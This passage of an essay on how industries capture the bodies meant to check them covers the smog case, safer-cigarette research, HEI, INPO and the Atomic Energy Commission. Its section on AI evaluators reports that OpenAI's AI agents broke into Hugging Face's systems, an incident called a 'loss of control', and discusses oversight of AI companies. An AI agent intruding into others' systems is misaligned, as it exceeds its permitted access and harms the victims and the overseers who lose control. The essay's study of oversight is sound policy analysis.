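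The carmakers argued that they had cooperated to solve the problem sooner. Time noted that the federal government had encouraged them to work together, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint work officials wanted. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), Judge Manuel Real called the results of their cooperation "less than spectacular", but he dismissed 34 suits by states, cities and others who wanted the companies to pay for fitting pollution controls to old cars. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition, while the plaintiffs' real complaint was dirty air. The plaintiffs had also chosen not to prove any specific delay, so no court decided how long the agreement had delayed cleaner cars.

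The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information on exhaust controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The court's looser *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) still banned agreements to delay exhaust-control devices but allowed joint research. It also required the companies to show the Justice Department any agreement restricting publicity about that research. The judgment expired after five years.

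By 1973 even the plaintiffs were telling Real that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy". The settlement may have contributed to this, but so did the much stricter clean air law that Congress passed in 1970.

### Designing a less hazardous cigarette

Cigarette companies had an extra reason to hesitate, because selling a safer cigarette could look like an admission that their other brands were dangerous. Many health officials still wanted the companies' help, because tens of millions of Americans smoked and few doctors expected them all to stop. Surgeon General Luther Terry called better filters a promising line of research after his 1964 report linked smoking to lung cancer. The cancer researcher Ernst Wynder argued in Life magazine that the technology that had put a man on the moon could produce a safer cigarette, as *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*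 recounts.

In 1968 the National Cancer Institute set up what became the Tobacco Working Group, where tobacco company scientists planned research with government and university researchers. The institute spent about $6 million a year on this research. *Science, industry, and tobacco harm reduction* (Parascandola, 2005) examines the company scientists' part in the institute's smoking programme between 1964 and 1980.

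Contractors made experimental cigarettes with different tobaccos, papers and additives. Machines smoked them in a fixed pattern, and laboratories collected the tar. Researchers then painted measured doses on the shaved backs of mice and counted the tumours. They tested four series of cigarettes this way. Some changes, such as replacing part of the leaf with sheets of reconstituted tobacco, produced tar that caused fewer tumours.

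The test used skin, which is a poor stand-in for lungs. A more basic limitation was that the researchers set each mouse's dose of tar, so the test could compare tars but could not show how much smoke a person would draw from each cigarette.

### How smokers undid the improvement

Smokers who switch to a weaker cigarette may take bigger puffs, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes to get their usual nicotine. Researchers call this compensation. The design of "light" cigarettes made it easy. Many had tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air. The holes stayed open in the testing machine, but *Reduced nicotine content cigarettes in smokers of low socioeconomic status* explains that a smoker's lips or fingers could cover them.

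If *c* is the fraction of the difference that a smoker makes up, then:

intake per cigarette = new yield + *c* × (old yield − new yield)

*Longitudinal study of long-term smoking behaviour* distinguishes complete compensation (*c* = 1), in which smokers make up all of a reduction in yield, from incomplete compensation (*c* between 0 and 1), in which they make up part of it. If a smoker switches from a cigarette that yields 18 milligrams of tar on the machine to one that yields 9, and does not compensate, their tar intake halves. One estimate, cited in *Comparative risk assessment of tobacco smoke constituents*, is that smokers make up about two-thirds of the difference in nicotine. If tar follows nicotine, this smoker takes in 15 milligrams per cigarette, a reduction of 17 per cent. If they also smoke 24 cigarettes a day instead of 20, their daily tar intake is the same as before the switch.

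Researchers disagreed about how much smokers compensated for lost nicotine. *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes*, a 1984 paper, cites several studies in which they compensated almost completely. Other researchers rejected the idea that smokers adjust their nicotine intake at all. *Tobacco Harm Reduction and the Evolution of Nicotine Dependence* (Parascandola, 2011) reports that surveys from the working group's time suggested that people who switched did not compensate, although a survey that counts cigarettes would not detect deeper puffs.

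The US Public Health Service concluded in 1966 that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful. It repeated this in 1979, but warned that smokers who switched might increase their risk by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had brought an important reduction in disease.

### What the companies knew

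Company papers disclosed in later lawsuits show that some firms knew more than they told the public. In 1958 a Philip Morris scientist wrote that evidence was building that heavy smoking contributed to lung cancer. FAMRI's *Efforts to Develop a “Safe Cigarette” Timeline* reports that he suggested a company with a safer cigarette would have a "wealth of ammunition" against its competitors. Ten years later a research chief at the same company referred to a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies that had discouraged in-house biological research. If the agreement worked as he implied, it resembled the carmakers' promise.

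In September 1975, while the working group was still testing cigarettes on mice, Philip Morris researchers found that smokers took larger puffs on Marlboro Lights than on regular Marlboros and took in just as much smoke. The company did not publish the result, which bore directly on whether the government's approach could work. Outside scientists spent years establishing the same thing. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major cigarette companies had deceived smokers about light cigarettes.

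These papers are strong evidence against the companies, but they do not show that every company scientist in the group acted in bad faith. Gio Gori, who ran the institute's programme, argued that a less harmful cigarette could save lives among people who would smoke despite their doctors' advice. He later consulted for the industry, which is a reason for caution about his argument, but many independent scientists had shared his view in the 1960s.

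British figures in the 1984 paper give this defence some support. After a large-scale switch to filter cigarettes in the early 1970s, lung cancer deaths fell among younger men, but total deaths did not fall, and rates among women kept rising. These figures are hard to interpret because lung cancer takes decades to develop and smoking habits were changing too. Even so, switching to filters probably reduced a smoker's risk much less than quitting would have. British doctors who gave up smoking cut their risk of lung cancer by about four-fifths within 12 years.

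### Four routes to capture

Capture, meaning control of a safety body's agenda, findings or pace by those it is meant to check, took several forms in these cases.

| Route | Sign to look for | Rule that might block it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The programme never studies how people really use the product, or whether companies should stop selling it | Independent scientists set the agenda and publish the proposals they reject, with reasons |
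| Controlling data and publication | All members must consent before anyone publishes, or finished reports stay private for years | Results come out by a fixed date, and members hand over their own relevant studies |
| Setting a common pace | Rivals announce the same dates, or plan privately for earlier ones | Members may not agree on dates, and any member may act first |
| Using participation as proof of good faith | Companies point to their joint research when opposing regulation | Regulators keep to their own timetable, and members may not cite the research in lobbying or advertising |

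**Choosing the question.** Companies can avoid studying a subject because of what the research might imply in court. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* explains that in the late 1970s the tobacco companies' international body, ICOSI, disbanded its group on smoking behaviour after one meeting because members feared that studies of the benefits of smoking would look like encouragement to smoke. Another group, on medical research, called a plan to pursue only favourable results "unethical" and "downright stupid", and the board disbanded it too. Independent scientists could have continued to pursue such questions, but they would have needed the companies' technical knowledge to study them well.

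**Controlling data and publication.** In September 1961 the carmakers' association completed a report on fuel that evaporates from cars. Some models lost more than twenty times as much as others, yet the companies did not clear the report for release to California until March 1965. The government's technical expert thought they might have been waiting to fix the worst models. A publication deadline would have ended that delay, but it would not have uncovered Philip Morris's 1975 study, which the company did on its own. A joint programme therefore also needs a duty to disclose, with penalties large enough that companies lose more by hiding a result than by revealing it.

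California's 1959 law let outside inventors trigger its requirement, so officials did not have to rely on the carmakers' word about what was possible. But the carmakers then used their own systems, which worked at least as well, so the inventors who had triggered the requirement sold them nothing. A government that wants outsiders to do this again would have to offer a prize or promise to buy their product.

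In Washington Post Magazine (1999), William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist, proposed a regulated market in which tobacco companies could admit their products' dangers without fear of lawsuits and compete to reduce them. Such a market might give companies a reason to act before their competitors, but injured smokers would lose a way to seek compensation.

A ban on companies agreeing when to introduce something should apply to safety measures. The carmakers delayed devices that would have reduced the hazard from their cars, whereas AI companies that agreed to slow the release of riskier models would be delaying the possible hazard itself.

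**Using participation as proof of good faith.** In November 1959 an American Motors official listed reasons to announce the crankcase valve before tests were complete. One was that an announcement before a state hearing on 4 December might slow regulation. The carmakers later presented the valve as a voluntary contribution to clean air. This tactic is hard to block because the valve did reduce pollution, and officials have to welcome a real improvement without giving up the next requirement in return.

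Governments have tried different ways of using company experts while limiting their influence. In the 1990s, Canada seated tobacco company scientists on two expert committees and printed their dissenting opinions directly beneath the majority's conclusions. An American committee on safer tobacco products excluded company scientists, although companies still offered it their research and advice, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts*. The American rule seems better for judging whether a product is safe, because company scientists can still explain how it works and answer questions but do not vote on the findings.

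## Safety bodies paid for by the industry they check

Even a committee with no company scientists relies on research that someone has to pay for. After the smog case, few people would have trusted carmakers to study the health effects of exhaust on their own, and the carmakers distrusted the science of the EPA, which wrote the rules. In 1980 the carmakers and the EPA set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to do the research, and each side agreed to pay half.

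The year before, after an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants, and they pay for all of it. INPO sends engineers from one company into another's plant and publishes almost nothing, whereas HEI publishes everything and keeps its sponsors away from the science.

### A research institute with two paymasters

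The carmakers split their half of HEI's core budget roughly by how many vehicles and engines each sells in the United States. No employee of a sponsor sits on HEI's board. The board's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had dismissed during the Watergate scandal, so neither side could easily claim him as an ally.

HEI's sponsors can suggest questions, but a research committee of independent scientists decides what to study, invites proposals and oversees the work. A review committee that had no part in choosing the study then examines the final report. If one committee did both jobs, its members would have to admit to a poor choice whenever a study turned out badly. HEI prints the review committee's commentary with the report.

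HEI publishes the results of every study it funds, including those that find no harm. Its sponsors cannot hold back a report the way the carmakers' association held back its study of evaporating fuel. HEI also avoids recommending regulations, which makes it easier for both sponsors to keep funding it.

HEI's findings have gone against both the industry and the EPA at different times. In 1999 an HEI panel decided that studies of railway workers could not support a numerical estimate of the cancer risk from diesel exhaust, which suited engine makers. In 2015 another panel decided that newer studies of miners and truck drivers could support one. In 2002 researchers found that the default settings of a statistics program had inflated the results of a large HEI study of air pollution and daily deaths. The estimated rise in deaths for each 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air fell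 from 0.41 per cent to 0.27 per cent, or 0.21 per cent by another method. HEI published the correction, although it weakened evidence that the EPA was using.

### Checking the air-pollution studies

HEI's hardest test was over two studies it had not commissioned. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The agency relied heavily on the Harvard Six Cities study and a larger one that used American Cancer Society records. Both followed adults for years and compared death rates in places with dirtier and cleaner air, after adjusting for smoking, weight, education and other differences.

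Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it refused and asked HEI to arrange an independent check. HEI appointed an expert panel to supervise and held a competition to choose the analysts. The winning team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, got the confidential records from both studies.

| | Harvard Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
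|---|---|---|
| People in the fine-particle analysis | 8,111 in 6 cities | About 295,000 in 50 metropolitan areas |
| Follow-up | 14 to 16 years | 7 years |
| Gap in fine particles between dirtiest and cleanest places | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Extra risk of death in the dirtiest place, original result | 26% | 17% |
| Same, after the reanalysis | 28% | 18% |

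Krewski's team first compared samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates. They found a few mistakes, including one that had ended the follow-up of some Six Cities participants too early, but correcting them hardly changed the results. The team then tried many other statistical models and added facts about each city that the original researchers had left out, such as its income and whether its population was shrinking.

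The link between particles and deaths held up, but critics of the original studies had been right to want a second look. In the Cancer Society data, the extra risk was 35 per cent for people who had not finished high school, 23 per cent for those who had finished but gone no further, and only 6 per cent for those with more education. Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also associated with deaths, and allowing for it weakened the association with particles.

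HEI published the reanalysis in July 2000, and it largely ended the argument over whether the Harvard researchers had done their calculations correctly. The courts upheld the fine-particle limits in 2001 and 2002, though mostly on legal grounds. The dispute over access to the data continued, and some opponents would not have accepted any check they had not done themselves. A House committee subpoenaed the data in 2013. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule giving less weight to studies whose data the public could not examine, but a court threw the rule out within weeks.

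Carmakers also had less at stake than the tobacco companies did. Fine particles come from power stations, steelworks and fires as well as vehicles, so evidence that the particles were harmful did not put the blame on vehicles alone. It is less clear that two-sided funding would continue after a finding that only the sponsors' product was to blame.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

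On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators believed from misleading instruments that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The building contained nearly all the radioactive material. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but recovered in time. Nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island heard about that incident.

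A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The industry founded INPO that December, and every company that operated a nuclear power plant joined. A typical inspection team has 15 to 20 people, some from INPO's staff and some on loan from other companies' plants. They spend about two weeks at a plant, roughly every two years, and watch shifts at work as well as read the paperwork. Experienced operators from other plants are hard to mislead, and they may also bring good ideas back to their own plants.

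INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The rating is confidential, but INPO shares it with the industry's chief executives, who care about each other's opinion. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president read out the ratings at their private yearly meeting, where those with poor plants sat among their peers.

A poor rating can cost a company money as well as embarrass it. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Because the owners pay for one another's accidents, they have a financial reason to want honest ratings.

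### "Hostages of each other"

Rees took his title from the industry's belief that an accident at any plant would hurt every operator. The companies had just seen this happen after Three Mile Island, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing new operating licences for a time and ordered expensive changes at plants whose operators had done nothing wrong. The NRC had taken over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975.

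Suppose an accident costs the plant's owner $2 billion, and costs each of 50 other companies $200 million in new rules and lost public support. The others together lose $10 billion, five times as much as the owner, so they should be willing to pay for inspections that the owner might consider excessive. This brings the companies' interests closer to the public's than a single company's would be, although it does not make them care about the $10 billion or more that the neighbours might lose.

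Most electricity companies were local monopolies in the 1980s, so one lost nothing by teaching another how to maintain a pump. It also helped that they expected any accident to become public.

### Peach Bottom

INPO could embarrass a company but could not close its plant. For years its inspectors privately criticised the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the company's managers did little. Then someone told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

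In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company in a letter that its recovery plan did not address the failures of its senior management. The letter became public, and within months the company's chief executive retired and its president resigned. The NRC later fined the company $1.25 million. The first reactor restarted in 1989, after two years out of service.

The case can support either side of the argument about self-regulation. INPO understood the plant's problems earlier and in more detail than the regulator did, and its letter helped remove the people responsible. But its private warnings achieved very little until the NRC had shut the plant, and local residents knew nothing about them in the meantime. These limits seem more important to me than they do to INPO's admirers.

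### Fewer emergency shutdowns

In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in a year's operation, but by about 2000 the median was zero. Over the same period the reactors' output rose from 56 to 88 per cent of their maximum. This is partly a measure of safety, because a well-maintained plant breaks down less.

INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every operator joined at once, leaving no similar plants outside it to compare. The NRC also tightened training rules and stationed its own inspectors at the plants after 1979. Several troubled reactors closed in the 1980s and 1990s, which improved the average without making any plant safer. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so an idle reactor cost its owner more. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), linked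 that change and the merging of ownership to a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance.

INPO's secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether plants improved after a bad rating. INPO argues that operators would stop admitting mistakes if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The campaign group Critical Mass sued the NRC to obtain INPO reports on accidents and near misses, and lost in 1992. The appeals court ruled that the government could withhold information that a company supplied voluntarily and did not normally release.

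The argument about candour is plausible, but it applies better to detailed interviews than to a single number from 1 to 5. Even with private candour, INPO missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse reactor, as did the NRC. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

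AI companies began admitting resident evaluators in the autumn of 2026, also after an accident. That July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

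Outside testing was not new, but it was limited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complained in January that evaluators often got too little access, information and time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that after the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged that the agents had worse judgement than people.

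On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic let in six staff from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research groups: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

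METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and their frontier staff, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce takes no payment either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Both are more financially independent than HEI or INPO, whose budgets depend on the firms. However, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

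Goodfire's position is less clear. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an inspection.

The six METR evaluators at Anthropic have desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

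OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce has six weeks to examine one set of tests and says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo has four months, but if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal chat, as Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Still, the Peach Bottom shutdown began with a tip about sleeping operators, and a rule that sends such tips through the company first will probably discourage them.

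Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far. Anthropic's less trusted evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

Apollo and Transluce write their own reports on OpenAI, which can ask them to redact confidential material. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI cannot have a finding redacted just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn least about the newest models.

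| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can redact | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEI | EPA and carmakers, equally | HEI publishes everything | No sponsor | The EPA may tighten its rules |
| INPO | Electricity companies | Ratings stay private | Does not arise | Peer pressure and higher premiums; the NRC can shut a plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | METR, without a veto | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Publicity |
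| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee from OpenAI | Transluce, on released models only | OpenAI can request it | Publicity; a full copy goes to a board committee |

### The first unwelcome findings

METR has already published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. On 5 November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

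Readers could not check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work began before the October agreement, under terms that let Anthropic remove any non-public information, so it does not yet test the narrower rules. An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was published without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Its findings were mild, however, so its publication is poor evidence of what a company would do with more serious ones.

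Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would add to the danger. Both reasons may be sincere, but both favour redaction, so an outsider cannot tell which one led to a particular cut. Nuclear operators seldom faced this problem, because they were not racing one another.

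McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis and add new safety measures, though METR's agreement did not oblige him to. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot make its examiners leave, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The companies also choose their evaluators, so a company that expects trouble from a strict group can invite a more lenient one next time.

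Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, has a more basic worry. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Krewski's team could rerun a calculation that most epidemiologists already understood, whereas METR also has to invent the calculation. If METR publishes only its conclusion, other researchers cannot find its mistakes.

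HEI's way of handling the Harvard records would deal with part of this. A second team, chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR, could sign the same confidentiality agreement, examine the redacted evidence and publish whether it reached the same answer. This would take some of Anthropic's staff time and slightly raise the risk of leaks, but Anthropic would not have to give competitors any training secrets.

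## When the state promotes the technology it must keep safe

The US government could appoint a second team to check METR's work, and the public might trust that team more than one a company had picked. But officials can also have reasons to prefer a particular answer. In 2026 the government wants American AI companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, and its armed forces buy the American companies' models. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which for twenty years both promoted nuclear power and decided whether it was safe.

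### One agency with two duties

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's bomb plants and laboratories. Five commissioners ran it, and contractors did most of the work. In 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees and its contractors had about 135,000, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992).

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to make weapons. The country did not urgently need more electricity. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the hurry to develop nuclear power mainly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would do so first. One commissioner warned of a "nuclear power race". Another said the great hazard was unnecessary regulation,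 which might stop the technology from ever developing.

The AEC faced an early test in 1956, when a group of electricity companies asked to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. Its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said they had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. They refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the experts' report.

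The companies still had to settle the safety questions before they could run the reactor. But by then they would have spent their money, and the AEC would have found it harder to refuse them permission. In 1966 a blockage in the reactor's cooling system melted some of its fuel, though nobody was hurt.

### Iodine from Hanford

The AEC's own weapons plants had no outside regulator. The largest releases of radioactivity came from Hanford, DuPont's wartime plutonium plant. Workers there dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and this process released iodine-131 into the air. The iodine settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank the milk.

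The simplest protection was to wait before processing the fuel. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so fuel stored for 80 days has only about a thousandth of its original iodine-131 left. In 1945 the Army wanted plutonium immediately, so workers processed the fuel much sooner than they did in later years. Hanford released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947, mostly in 1945, according to a government-funded study in the 1990s; the Three Mile Island accident released fewer than 20.

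The Army was in charge for most of that time, but the AEC had taken over by December 1949, when Hanford's operators deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still held a quarter of its iodine. This secret experiment, the "Green Run", released roughly 8,000 curies and was apparently meant to help the Air Force learn to detect Soviet plutonium plants. Local people found out about it in 1986.

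It is uncertain how much harm the iodine did. A federal study of 3,440 people who had been children in the area found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. But the estimates relied on memories of how much milk a child had drunk some fifty years earlier, so the study cannot rule out harm. Whatever the risk, secrecy meant parents could not choose to stop giving their children the milk.

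### Who controlled the safety budget

In the late 1960s electricity companies ordered dozens of reactors, many of them far larger than any then running. AEC experts realised that a melted core in such a large reactor might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which is supposed to flood the core with water if a pipe breaks. Nobody had tried one in a real accident. The AEC planned to test one in a small reactor in Idaho, but the date slipped from 1971 to late 1974.

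Milton Shaw ran both the AEC's development of new reactors and its research on the safety of existing ones. He, the commissioners and Congress all gave priority to the breeder reactor. Spending on the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

Some of the causes lay outside Shaw's office. Walker describes poor management by the Idaho contractor and tight limits from the White House budget office, which asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors. Manufacturers thought much of the research was unnecessary. Still, Shaw could take money from safety research without asking anyone whose main job was safety.

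A made-up example shows why someone in his position might do so. Suppose a $10 million test has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault. Fixing the fault would delay the reactor programme, at a cost of $200 million, but would prevent $500 million of expected damage to the public. After its own cost, the test is worth $50 million on average to the country, but minus $50 million to an official whom Congress judges only on the programme's progress.

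### Would the water reach the core?

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces enough heat to melt itself. The uranium sits in thousands of thin metal tubes called fuel rods. If the cooling water escapes, the rods heat up, swell and react with steam, which makes them brittle. Emergency water must reach the rods before they block its path or shatter. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on computer programs to predict whether it would, but experiments at two of the commission's own laboratories in 1970 and early 1971 cast doubt on the predictions.

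| What researchers tested | What designers expected | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency water in a small model core, Idaho | Water would refill the core | About 90 per cent ran out through the broken pipe |
| Swelling of fuel rods, Oak Ridge | No more than 60 per cent | Possibly more than 100 per cent |
| Heat that makes fuel rods brittle, Oak Ridge | No failure below about 1,480°C | Brittle after 2 minutes at 1,370°C, or 35 minutes at 1,070°C |

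The Idaho result was alarming but hard to apply to a real reactor. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power station, and the model had only one cooling loop, while a real reactor has two to four. The result mainly showed that the computer programs had failed to predict what would happen, and the AEC was using similar programs to approve reactors.

The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet, and did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it until two members had heard about them on a visit. The Washington Post broke the story in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling, which set a maximum calculated temperature of about 1,260°C for the fuel rods. That month it also stopped funding the fuel-rod experiments at Oak Ridge. The laboratory's head of safety research protested that "no one really knows what will happen in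 a reactor core."

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the interim rules and began to contest them at licensing hearings for individual plants. The AEC responded with a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972. It sat for 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

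The AEC appointed the hearing board, supplied the official witnesses and would make the final decision. Its opponents could cross-examine witnesses but could not force anyone to testify or hand over documents. The outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards stayed away. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to the AEC's chairman, they insisted that the public should see their advice only as written reports on which they all agreed. That may have helped them speak frankly in private, but it also hid their disagreements. A senior AEC official later admitted that three of the members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the rules.

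The AEC's own staff did the most damage to its case. The fullest account is *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974), by Primack and von Hippel, who plainly sympathise with the critics but quote heavily from the transcript. Shortly before the AEC issued the interim rules, two of its specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, warned that the computer programs were too uncertain to justify licences. Norman Lauben, who helped to write the rules, testified that if one variable were 20 per cent lower, cooling systems that passed might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said the variable was uncertain by about that much. The head of the AEC's task force disagreed with Lauben, then conceded that Lauben understood the subject better. An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts.

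Dissenters' careers suffered. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had made his laboratory cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. When a lawyer asked Shaw whether this was censoring, Shaw said yes and explained that reports should contain facts without speculation. Haire later lost his job as head of the safety programme. Officials denied that this was a reprisal, but the president of his company had warned that staff who upset the AEC might lose their positions.

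The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the Oak Ridge scientists to give their views without reservation. But in autumn 1972, while the hearing was still under way, the AEC told its local boards to ignore the cooling question and go ahead with licensing 17 more plants.

### The new limits

The commissioners issued their final rules on 28 December 1973. They lowered the maximum temperature to 1,204°C (2,200°F) and added a limit on oxidation, because the Oak Ridge tests had shown that time mattered as well as temperature. The calculated reaction with steam could consume no more than 17 per cent of the thickness of a tube's wall, or about 0.1 millimetres of a wall 0.6 millimetres thick.

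*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces both numbers mainly to experiments at Oak Ridge, the laboratory whose scientists had criticised the interim rules. Researchers there heated tubes in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and squeezed or struck the rings. This showed how much damage the metal could take before it shattered instead of bending. Other tests, in which hot tubes survived the plunge into water, suggested a looser limit might be safe. The commissioners found these tests reassuring but would not rely on them, because nobody knew all the forces that would act on a rod in a real accident.

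That caution has held up well. In later tests, tubes that could move freely survived with a large margin, while tubes fixed at both ends came closer to failing near the 17 per cent limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually concluded that parts of the required calculations were more cautious than newer evidence justified. The critics were right that the AEC had licensed reactors without knowing enough, but the cooling systems were probably safer than they feared.

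They had wanted the AEC to stop licensing water-cooled reactors until it had better evidence, while most manufacturers wanted looser interim limits. Neither side got what it wanted. When opponents asked a court to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, the judges sided with the AEC, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records.

### The split, and the case against it

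The AEC first tried a smaller reform. In May 1973 its next chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw, who left soon afterwards. The following year Congress abolished the agency. From January 1975 the NRC handled licensing and safety, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration handled promotion and weapons. The new administration also inherited the plutonium works at Hanford, which still had no outside regulator.

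Safety was one motive for splitting the AEC, which critics had compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon also wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and do it faster, because an Arab oil embargo had just caused an energy crisis.

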